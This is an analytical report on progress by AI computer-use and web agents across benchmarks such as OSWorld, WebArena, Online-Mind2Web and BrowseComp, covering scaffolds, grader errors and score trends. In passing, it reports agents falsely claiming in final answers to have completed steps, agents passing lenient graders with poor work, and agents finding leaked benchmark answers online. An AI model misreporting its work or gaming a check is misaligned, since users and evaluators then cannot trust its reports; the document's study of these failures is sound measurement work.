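The best-measured distortion comes from Anthropic's scaffold, the software through which the model operates the computer. In 2026 the company fixed a scaffold tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen and allowed up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of output per turn. Mythos Preview's score rose from 79.6% to 85.4% on the revised scaffold.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained about 6 points. CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld* relays an Anthropic statement from February 2026 that its Sonnet models had reached 72.5%, and Steel's leaderboard now lists Sonnet 4.6 at 78.5% on the revised software.

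The latest published scores rise from 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 to 85.4% for Mythos Preview, a rate of 2.5 log-odds a year. With Mythos Preview's older score, the rate is 1.7. The difference comes from a better zoom tool and longer outputs, so using the latest scores would show a misleading acceleration in early 2026. The older score is safer to compare with those of earlier models, although Anthropic may have made smaller changes between earlier releases too.

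Scores level off after April 2026. Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max all scored between 85.0% and 86.1%, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The differences are too small to rank the models or estimate a rate of improvement.

### Epoch AI's task-by-task review

Epoch AI also examined what the tasks require. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample.

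About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In one, the agent must force a frozen word processor to close from the command line. In about another 30%, the agent can avoid much of the clicking by writing a short program. For example, it can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value from the cell above by editing the file directly, and the grader will accept the result. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets even when its scaffold included no tool for running code.

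As a result, better coding can raise OSWorld scores without any improvement in using a graphical interface. This probably inflated the apparent growth in computer-use skill in 2025, when models were also getting better at programming, but it cannot explain the whole rise. The 38.1% score of January 2025 could in principle have come entirely from the 45% of tasks that are easy to script and need little clicking. An agent that scores 86.1% must pass at least about three quarters of the other tasks, even if it passes all of the easy-to-script ones.

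More recent evidence suggests that the graphical interface is no longer much of an obstacle to agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, allowing only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The best scored 98%. Replacing the browser with code tools added 2 to 3 points and cut the cost by half to two thirds. The result shows how capable agents were by December 2026, but not when they learned to use the interface.

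About 10% of OSWorld tasks contain serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the grader. Most of these errors lower the highest score agents can reach, which makes later progress look slower than it was. With a ceiling of 95%, the rate from September 2025 to April 2026 becomes 2.0 log-odds a year instead of 1.7. Some errors instead let agents pass with poor work. In one task, the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. The 90.2% score from August 2026 shows that the ceiling is above 90%, either because agents pass some of the faulty tasks or because the team has since repaired them. Rescaling for broken tasks is therefore a useful check, but the result depends too much on the assumed ceiling to count as a finding.

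Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live websites. One grader checks for specific elements in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. Between repairs, changes to the sites gradually lower scores and hide some progress. A repair then restores the lost points all at once, which can look like a jump in ability.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to count. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed over a task that asks the agent to "align" a text box, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. A model that gets better at guessing the intended meaning will score higher without getting better at operating a computer. Many users would also want a model that guesses well, so this gain is real, but it may not belong in a trend for computer use.

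Grading only the final state may also hide some mistakes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used more than 67,000 human annotations to divide more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and had language models judge whether agents achieved them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. The two scores measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to treat a score in the mid-80s as the share of desktop work an agent does properly.

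### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. The team built and hosted 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, to avoid the problems with live websites.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must read a guide to the company's rules, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to orders in an email account and a bank account, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim arrives while the agent is working. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

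The graders run an average of about 27 checks per task, and the results are reported as two scores. Full completion, which Epoch AI charts, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. It is the closer equivalent of the original OSWorld score. Partial credit is the average share of checks that pass, weighted by each check's importance.

| Model | Task files | Full completion | Partial credit |
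|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The June figures come from *OSWorld 2.0* and the August ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. All are for runs of up to 500 steps. Opus 4.8, which passed more than 83% of the original OSWorld tasks, completed only about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Much of the difficulty came from the tasks' length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

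*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the task, and few to errors in clicking or coding. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

The new task files explain only part of the rise from 20.6% to 41.7%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives partial-credit scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5, apparently on earlier files. When Anthropic retested the two models on the August files, their scores were 6.8 and 4.8 points higher. A change of that size would account for roughly a quarter of the 23-point difference in partial credit between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns against comparing its August results directly with earlier ones. It scored a task as zero when its safety filters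 interrupted Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, which may have lowered both models' scores.

Partial credit also rose on the tasks that agents didn't finish, from an average of 43% of the available credit for Opus 4.8 to 62% for Fable 5.1. Users may still have to redo much of such a task, particularly if the missing step is the one that submits the claim.

Later scores use another version of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports partial credit on a set of OSWorld 2.1 tasks that run offline: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on these tasks, compared with 77.9% on the August files, so joining the two series would overstate progress by more than 5 points. The page gives no full-completion scores for this version.

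With 108 tasks, even comparisons on identical files are imprecise. The 5.6-point gain in full completion from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the two results are independent. Averaging five runs does little to reduce the error that comes from having so few tasks.

The OSWorld 2.0 results show that agents kept improving after the original benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. Every model in the results came after the transition, so they can't show whether agents improved faster than before it. Running GPT-4o and the 2024 Claude models on the new tasks would provide a baseline. Those models would probably complete almost none of the tasks, so the comparison would have to rely on partial credit.

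## Website navigation: WebArena, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

OSWorld has only one score from before the first reasoning model. WebArena has at least three, so it gives a better idea of how fast agents were improving before September 2024. The record score on WebArena rose at about the same pace afterwards, or more slowly. In contrast, on Online-Mind2Web, where people graded agents working on live websites, two agents from early 2025 scored about twice as high as four agents from 2024. The results most likely differ because developers had spent 2024 fitting their agents to WebArena's six sites.

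### Copied sites, live sites and graders

Zhou and colleagues produced WebArena's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates, about three times each. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site that matches the user's account on another. A program checks the agent's work by inspecting the site's pages or database, or by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. Because the sites are fixed copies, developers can study them in advance and write site-specific instructions for their agents.

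*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced tasks on 15 live websites. Because fixed answers to such tasks soon go out of date, it used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge from each agent's screenshots and final answer whether the agent had succeeded. These judgments matched human judgments 85.3% of the time.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, most of them taken from an older collection called Mind2Web. The team checked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The team also built an automatic grader, WebJudge, which lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. Its verdicts matched the human ones about 85% of the time.

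### WebArena's record since 2023

Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report the scores of SteP and of their own system in *cotomi Act*. WebPilot's score comes from *WebNavigator* (2026), and the other scores after 2023 come from Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard.

| Date | System | Score | Model | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Zhou and colleagues' agent | 14.4% | GPT-4 | – |
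| Apr 2024 | SteP | 33.5% | GPT-4 Turbo | Scaffold |
| Aug 2024 | WebPilot | 37.2% | GPT-4o | Scaffold |
| Aug 2024 | Jace.AI | 57.1% | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Oct 2024 | AgentOccam with a judge | 45.7% | GPT-4 Turbo | Scaffold |
| Dec 2024 | ScribeAgent | 53.0% | GPT-4o and a fine-tuned 32B model | Scaffold and fine-tuning |
| Jan 2025 | Operator | 58.1% | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | New model and site hints |
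| Feb 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New model and scaffold |
| Dec 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | GPT-5 | New model and scaffold |
| Jan 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% | Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned 72B model | New model and scaffold |
| Feb 2026 | WebTactix | 73.2% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | New model and scaffold |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7% | – | People corrected the grades |

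WebTactix's reported score of 74.3% excludes 13 tasks. Its 594 successes are 73.2% of all 812 tasks. The table omits DeepSky's 66.9% from September 2025 because it has no public write-up.

If the proprietary system Jace.AI counts, the October and December 2024 systems set no record, and Operator beat the old record by only one point. The rates below are therefore calculated both with and without Jace.AI. Both versions end with WebTactix rather than cotomi Act because people corrected cotomi Act's grades.

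| Period | Scores | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 to Aug 2024 | 14.4% to 37.2% | 21 | 1.2 |
| Aug 2024 to Feb 2026 | 37.2% to 73.2% | 24 | 1.0 |
| Jul 2023 to Aug 2024, with Jace.AI | 14.4% to 57.1% | 39 | 1.9 |
| Aug 2024 to Feb 2026, with Jace.AI | 57.1% to 73.2% | 11 | 0.5 |

Without Jace.AI, the pace hardly changed. With it, progress in log-odds slowed to about a quarter of its earlier rate.

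Progress after August 2024 was uneven. Without Jace.AI, the record rose from 37.2% to 61.7% in six months, a rate of 2.0 log-odds a year, and then by only 0.5 log-odds over the next twelve months. Almost two thirds of the six-month gain, measured in log-odds, came by December 2024 from agents using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. These are not reasoning models, although the timing of the faster rise seems to fit the arrival of such models.

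Even without Jace.AI, WebArena has three record scores before September 2024, the minimum needed to estimate a level jump and a slope change separately. If the break is set at September 2024, the fitted rate falls from 1.2 log-odds a year to 0.7, with a jump of 0.3. If it is set at January 2025, the rate falls from 1.3 to 0.6, with a jump of 0.2.

The slowdown is uncertain. The September change in rate is −0.5, with a sampling margin of about 0.25 if all 812 tasks were independent. If tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, the margin would be nearly as large as the change. The earlier rate is also weakly supported, because it rests on three early scores, each from a different scaffold.

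Faulty tasks could be holding down the later scores, since people passed only 78% of the tasks they tried. If no agent could score above 85%, the rates would be 1.3 before September and 1.1 after. With a ceiling of 80%, they would be about equal. An acceleration appears only if the ceiling is below 80%, not far above the record score.

### Scaffolds before 2025, models after

GPT-4o's WebArena scores show how much a scaffold can add. WebArena's maintainers measured GPT-4o at 13.1% in a plain scaffold in May 2024, no better than GPT-4 a year earlier. WebPilot reached 37.2% with GPT-4o that August, and WebOperator reached 54.6% in December 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o over that period, but most of the 41-point gain must have come from the scaffolds.

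Those gains had mostly stopped by the end of 2024. The best GPT-4o system scored 53.0% in December 2024 and 54.6% a year later. GPT-4 Turbo's best score rose from 45.7% in October 2024 to only 46.9% in April 2026. Over 2025, the overall record rose from 53.0% to 71.2% with newer models. Fewer teams were still working on the old models, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the contrast suggests that the record's fairly steady rise came mostly from better scaffolds until the end of 2024 and mostly from better models after that.

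New models still needed a good scaffold to score well. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)*, a collection of results on a reworked version of the benchmark, lists GPT-5 at 26.4% with the basic scaffold and about 70% with AgentOccam. The AgentOccam result is roughly 25 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original benchmark with a close variant of that scaffold.

Many of these scaffolds included information about the test sites. According to Oyamada and colleagues, SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent all used prompts about particular sites' menus and navigation. Their own system was given only clarifications of the answer format. It scored 80.4% on the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, while the people scored 78.2%. Those tasks are slightly easier for agents than the full set, so comparing an agent's score on the full set with the human 78% slightly understates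 how well the agent does relative to people.

### Errors in WebArena's grading

WebArena's checker may also have hidden some progress. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from another team's study, in which people and the checker graded the same runs:

| Model | People | WebArena's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
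| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checker rejected many more successful runs from the two strongest models than from the others, which shrank Claude's lead over GPT-4o from 13 points to 5. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 80 runs per model, so these gaps are rough. But if the pattern holds generally, WebArena understates the improvement of general-purpose models. Systems built for the benchmark are less affected, because their developers learn what wording the checker accepts.

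*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. About 15% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected a valid result. Correcting errors at that rate would raise a score of 73% by about 4 points.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena with audited tasks and answers and a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same run. The corrected version still depends on outside files. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop 23 of the 812 tasks because its team could not download the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks require.

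OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on the corrected version of WebArena, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The gain was much larger on OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop use, where the score rose from 47.3% to 75.0%.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) used human reviewers to check the grades for every task in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena with 165 selected tasks. With a limit of 25 steps, GPT-5.5 passed 63 tasks (38%) in the best setup. Common failures included scrolling in loops, answering too early and giving commands in the wrong format. A 2026 model in a modest scaffold can thus score lower than AgentOccam did with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 (45.7%), though the two scores come from different selections of tasks.

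Neither corrected version has a series of scores from before the transition, and neither does the newest successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). It has 20 applications and 300 tasks, 79 of which require listening to audio or watching video. The best agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. WebArena-Pro resets every application between tasks, unlike the original WebArena, where one task's changes can spoil a later one.

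### WebVoyager's easy tasks

WebVoyager scores started high and rose quickly. The first agent passed 59.1% of the tasks in January 2024. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% for Agent-E, released that July. By March 2025, Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboard* listed Browser Use, an open-source agent, at 89.1% and Operator at 87%. The top score rose by 1.3 log-odds a year up to July 2024 and by at least 1.6 a year after that, so progress appears to have accelerated if we look only at this benchmark.

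Xue and colleagues tested how much skill those scores required. They built a deliberately simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It never used the website's own search, filters or forms. The agent completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it completed nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

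WebVoyager's grader also marked too many runs as successful. Agents sometimes claimed in their final answer to have done things they had not done, and the grader counted those claims as true. For runs on Online-Mind2Web, its verdicts matched human verdicts only 74% of the time with GPT-4o and 79% with o4-mini, a reasoning model.

### Six agents graded by people

For the main test, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. The models in the table come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard.

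| Agent | Released | Model | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Early 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 30.7% |
| Agent-E | Jul 2024 | GPT-4o | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | Late 2024 | GPT-4o | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 29.0% |
| Operator | Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 56.3% |

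Browser Use and Operator scored about the same on WebVoyager, but on the harder Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use scored 59 points lower and Operator 26 points lower. Operator passed twice as many Online-Mind2Web tasks as Browser Use, which did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Much of the apparent progress of 2024 may have come from an easy test with a lenient grader. The results support this, but the equal scores of SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use are limited evidence because all three ran on GPT-4o. They show that newer scaffolds did not beat an older one around the same model. They don't show that models had stopped improving, because nobody ran SeeAct on its original model for comparison. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different model trained to use a computer, is better evidence of a plateau.

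The other reading is that real progress arrived with the transition, since the only two agents that clearly improved date from January and February 2025. From Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, the score rose by 27 points, with a 95% margin of about 8 if the two results are independent. The gain also appears at every level of difficulty:

| Tasks | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
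| Easy (up to 5 steps) | 56.6% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| Medium (6 to 10 steps) | 20.3% | 49.0% | 1.3 |
| Hard (11 steps or more) | 14.9% | 32.4% | 1.0 |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks therefore cannot have produced the jump. Operator raised the Online-Mind2Web record from SeeAct's 30.7% to 61.3% in one step, a rise of about 1.3 log-odds. Excluding Jace.AI, WebArena's record took about a year to rise that much before September 2024.

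The cause of the jump is less clear. Steel.dev labels the Claude 3.7 run "w/o thinking", meaning extended reasoning was off, so longer reasoning during the task can't explain that gain, although the model's training could. Operator did work longer, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it passed and up to 44 minutes on hard ones. It also rechecked the requirements and corrected its own filters, which the other agents seldom did. Even so, wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 58% of its errors.

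Newer models gained much less in the old scaffold, SeeAct. On the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, run by Princeton researchers, SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42.3%, the highest of 22 runs. SeeAct with GPT-4o, a model released 15 months earlier, scored about 12 points lower, though the comparison is approximate because the two tests may have been graded differently. *WebNavigator* reports 41.3% with GPT-4o and 52.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, using its own scaffold for both. Changing the model thus added 11 or 12 points in each scaffold, compared with the 27 to 32 points that separate the two 2025 agents from Claude 3.5.

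This may also explain why WebArena shows no comparable jump. By the end of 2024, developers had tailored their scaffolds to its six sites and raised GPT-4o systems to 53%, so Operator's 58% was a gain of only 5 points. It is harder to write detailed instructions for Online-Mind2Web's 136 changing sites, and a model trained to browse had a much larger advantage there.

### Scores in 2026 and who graded them

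By April 2026, the leading Online-Mind2Web scores were above 90%. Steel.dev lists Browser Use's cloud agent at 97.0%, as scored by Browser Use's own grader. OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for its earlier Atlas browser agent. OpenAI used a different, screenshot-based grader and has not published the runs. Two other systems, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and one from TinyFish, scored 90.5% and 90.0%, and their developers published all 300 results.

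The highest score from human graders is lower, at 78.7%. It belongs to Navigator, an agent from the company Yutori, which also supplied the figures for its competitors:

| System | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge gave the first three systems lower scores than people did and Claude 4.5 a higher one, which moved Claude 4.5 from last place to second. The differences run in both directions, so no constant correction can convert WebJudge scores into human scores or the reverse.

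High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. If an agent completes 80% of the tasks, and a grader accepts every success but also half of the failures, the agent will score 90%. The grader will still agree with people on 90% of the tasks. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97% agreement with people for a grader that also checks the requests an agent's browser sends to the website, compared with 87% for WebJudge. Those tests used runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, so they don't show how well the new grader works on the much stronger agents of 2026.

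The safest series to use is therefore the one graded only by humans. It rises from about 30% in October 2024 to 61.3% in January 2025, and to 78.7% for Navigator, which appeared between September 2025 and February 2026. The last increase works out to roughly 1 log-odds unit a year, close to WebArena's pace before the transition. On this evidence, web agents made one large jump in early 2025 and then improved at an ordinary rate. The scores above 90% could mean progress was faster in 2026, but only if human graders confirm them.

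The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, lists human and automatic grades separately and publishes its human graders' verdict on every task. But testing older agents now can't fully fill the gaps in the score history, because the websites keep changing and the benchmark's makers replace tasks that stop working. An old agent tested today would face different pages than it would have in 2024.

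## Persistent web research: BrowseComp and deep-research agents

On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the open web, a single product raised the best score from under 10% to 51.5%. This looks like a one-time jump, but its size is uncertain, partly because the question writers threw out questions that older models could answer. Since then, the record has risen by about 1.5 log-odds a year, close to the pace on OSWorld. The benchmark has no trend from before the transition, so it can't be used to tell whether progress sped up afterward.

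### Why the questions take persistence

In the earlier invented example, a retired ship's engineer founded a museum that later lost its roof in a storm. Suppose no single page contains all of these facts. The museum's website names the founder but not his trade, which appears only in his obituary in a local newspaper. A parish newsletter reports the storm damage but calls the building "the old sail loft". A search for all the clues at once returns large maritime museums.

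The agent has to pick one clue, build a list of candidates from it and check them one by one. Most won't fit, but some will come close, such as a better-known museum that lost its roof but was founded by a naval captain. An agent that stops at one of these gives a confident wrong answer. If each new search had a 5% chance of finding the decisive page, an agent would find it 10% of the time with two searches, 40% with ten and 72% with 25.

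OpenAI's human trainers wrote each BrowseComp question by starting from a fact and combining several of its characteristics until the fact was hard to find. According to InfoQ, they checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches, and aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that trainers attempted 1,255 of the BrowseComp questions and solved 29.2% within two hours. Only 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer, so people got about a quarter of the questions right. Some mismatches may be human mistakes, but others may come from questions with a second valid answer, which would put the highest reachable score somewhat below 100%.

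### The launch comparison

The agent behind the jump, deep research, takes 5 to 30 minutes per request and writes a report with citations. When it launched in February 2025, OpenAI's most expensive plan allowed only 100 requests a month because of the computation they required. In OpenAI's internal tests, the agent passed more tasks when it could make more tool calls. OpenAI warned that the agent could confuse rumours with authoritative information and often failed to convey its uncertainty. BrowseComp tests only part of this work, since it grades a short answer and not the quality of the report.

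OpenAI published these scores with the benchmark in April 2025, and Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists them:

| System | Could browse | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | 9.9% |
| Deep research | Yes | 51.5% |

The two GPT-4o rows isolate the effect of a browser because the model is the same in both. The browser helped with about 16 of the 1,266 questions, so GPT-4o evidently had trouble using it for this kind of search.

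Neither GPT-4o nor o1 had a browser in the second comparison, so o1's 9.9% must have come from remembered facts and reasoning about the clues. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the score, since GPT-4.5, a newer and larger chat model, scored only 0.9%. The comparison still can't separate the effect of o1's reasoning training from the effects of other differences between the models, such as which facts each had learned.

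Deep research differed from o1 in having a newer model (a version of o3), a browser, reinforcement learning on browsing tasks and many minutes to work on each question. Comparing it with GPT-4o plus a browser removes only the browser difference. The results don't include o1 with a browser, which would show how far reasoning and search tools could get without training on browsing tasks.

The nearest substitute is a series of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its reasoning model R1-0528, released in May 2025, scored 8.9% on BrowseComp with a search tool and a pre-defined workflow. Its later models V3.1 and V3.2, which ran as search agents, scored 30.0% and 51.4%. Reasoning and search were not enough for a high score in this case, although the fixed workflow may have held R1-0528 back.

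Deep research also had the advantage of being trained for tasks like those in BrowseComp, according to an OpenAI statement relayed by Weights & Biases and Steel.dev. In its launch announcement, two months before the benchmark came out, OpenAI mentioned only training on "hard browsing and reasoning tasks". Part of the 51.5% may reflect practice at this style of question more than general research skill.

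That practice may have added little to OpenAI's general tool training. The general-purpose models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 49.7% and 51.5% with browsing and Python. The gap between o3 and deep research is within the sampling error, and o4-mini is a smaller model. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools, possibly on similar tasks, so their scores don't show what a model could do without such training.

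### How much the filter lowered early scores

The starting scores are low partly because trainers kept a question only if GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of deep research all failed it.

Suppose trainers wrote 1,000 draft questions, and an old agent could reliably answer 100 of them while a new one could answer the same 100 and 400 more. On the full set, the agents would score 10% and 50%. If the trainers then removed the 100 questions the old agent could answer, the scores would be 0% and 44%. The gap would grow only from 40 to 44 percentage points, but in log-odds it would become infinite.

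The actual filter was less strict than this, since o1 still scored 9.9%. A model that fails a question once may pass it on another attempt. The filter also removed questions that the early version of deep research could answer, which probably lowered the released version's score too. The bias therefore affects scores both before and after the jump, though it should affect the older models more.

The trainers did not use R1-0528 to select questions, and it still scored under 9%, so the filter is unlikely to explain all of the low early scores. The filter may have had some effect, though, because different reasoning models often get the same questions wrong.

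The jump appears much smaller on GAIA, an older benchmark that tests assistants on practical questions that may require browsing, files and other tools. Developers had been working on GAIA for more than a year when deep research came out. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt per question, compared with a previous record of 63.6%. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, the score rose from 42.3% to 47.6%.

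The contrast resembles the one between WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, where a new kind of agent gained little on the benchmark that developers had already worked on for a long time. But GAIA could understate the gain. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and blocked several websites during its own test. If earlier teams did not do the same, their scores may have been too high.

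### Scores after the first jump

The table gives the best score in each month with a new record, excluding teams of agents. The ChatGPT agent score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the last two scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from Steel.dev.

| Release | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Deep research | 51.5% |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
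| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| By Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

Teams of agents score higher. R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team.

Progress on this series was roughly steady after the first jump. A straight line through the table's scores rises by 1.5 log-odds a year and is within about 3.5 percentage points of each score. The apparent slowdown in 2026 may come from a ceiling on scores. If faulty questions limited the score to 95%, the average rate would be about 2.0 log-odds a year and the later gains would look larger.

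At 1.5 log-odds a year, the gap between deep research and GPT-4o with a browser would represent more than two and a half years of progress, but OpenAI released the two systems nine months apart. Some of that gap comes from the filter and from training on similar tasks.

The records also mix products, general models and more expensive "Pro" versions. ChatGPT agent, for example, scored 14 points higher than GPT-5, which came out a month later. The agent had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal. OpenAI's standard models make a more consistent series, although their progress was much less even. These rates use the months of release:

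| Period | Models | Scores | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr to Aug 2025 | o3 to GPT-5 | 49.7% to 54.9% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Aug to Dec 2025 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 54.9% to 65.8% | 33 | 1.4 |
| Dec 2025 to Mar 2026 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 65.8% to 82.7% | 68 | 3.6 |
| Mar to Sep 2026 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra | 82.7% to 91.5% | 18 | 1.6 |

Progress appears to accelerate quickly in the first three rows, but the fourth row makes a lasting acceleration less likely. Sampling error is too small to explain that burst, since the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, but there are other explanations.

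BrowseComp questions vary greatly in difficulty. Weights & Biases reports that deep research solved some questions in all 64 attempts and others in none. Most of the unsolved questions were answerable, because the agent could find supporting evidence when given the answer. This split can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, even when scores are converted to log-odds.

Changes in the test setup could also have contributed. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4's score at the highest reasoning setting but gives no setting for GPT-5.2. More computation per question usually raises BrowseComp scores, as does running several attempts and choosing among the answers.

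An agent's score also depends on how it handles its memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search fills that space with web pages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when its scaffold condensed the history and 78.6% when it discarded the history and let the model continue from a clean start. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gained 15.5 points from managing its history. These gains are about as large as the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

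The search tool can make an even larger difference. The search company Parallel ran GPT-5.4 in one scaffold with a limit of 25 searches and page visits. The model scored between 40% and 53% depending on the search service, and it scored highest with Parallel's own. Parallel has an obvious interest in that ranking, but even its highest figure is about 30 points below the 82.7% that OpenAI reported for the same model in its own setup.

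At least one outside test comes close to a laboratory's figure. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 with several search providers in August 2026. Its best setup scored 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2 to 91.3%, which includes the 90.8% in OpenAI's comparison. High scores in 2026 are therefore credible, but differences of a point or two between models are weak evidence of which is better.

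### Leaked answers

An agent that searches the live web can come across the benchmark's answers. Researchers quote sample questions in papers, and programmers post test results in public code repositories. As these pages accumulate, later agents have more chances to find an answer without doing the research, which would make scores rise faster than the agents' research ability.

OpenAI described two defences when it released o3. It blocked websites where it had seen models find answers, and it used a reasoning model to check each attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give away the answer. Flagged attempts counted as failures. This can also penalize honest work, since most rejected attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, involved problems whose exact solutions were available on several sites unrelated to the exam.

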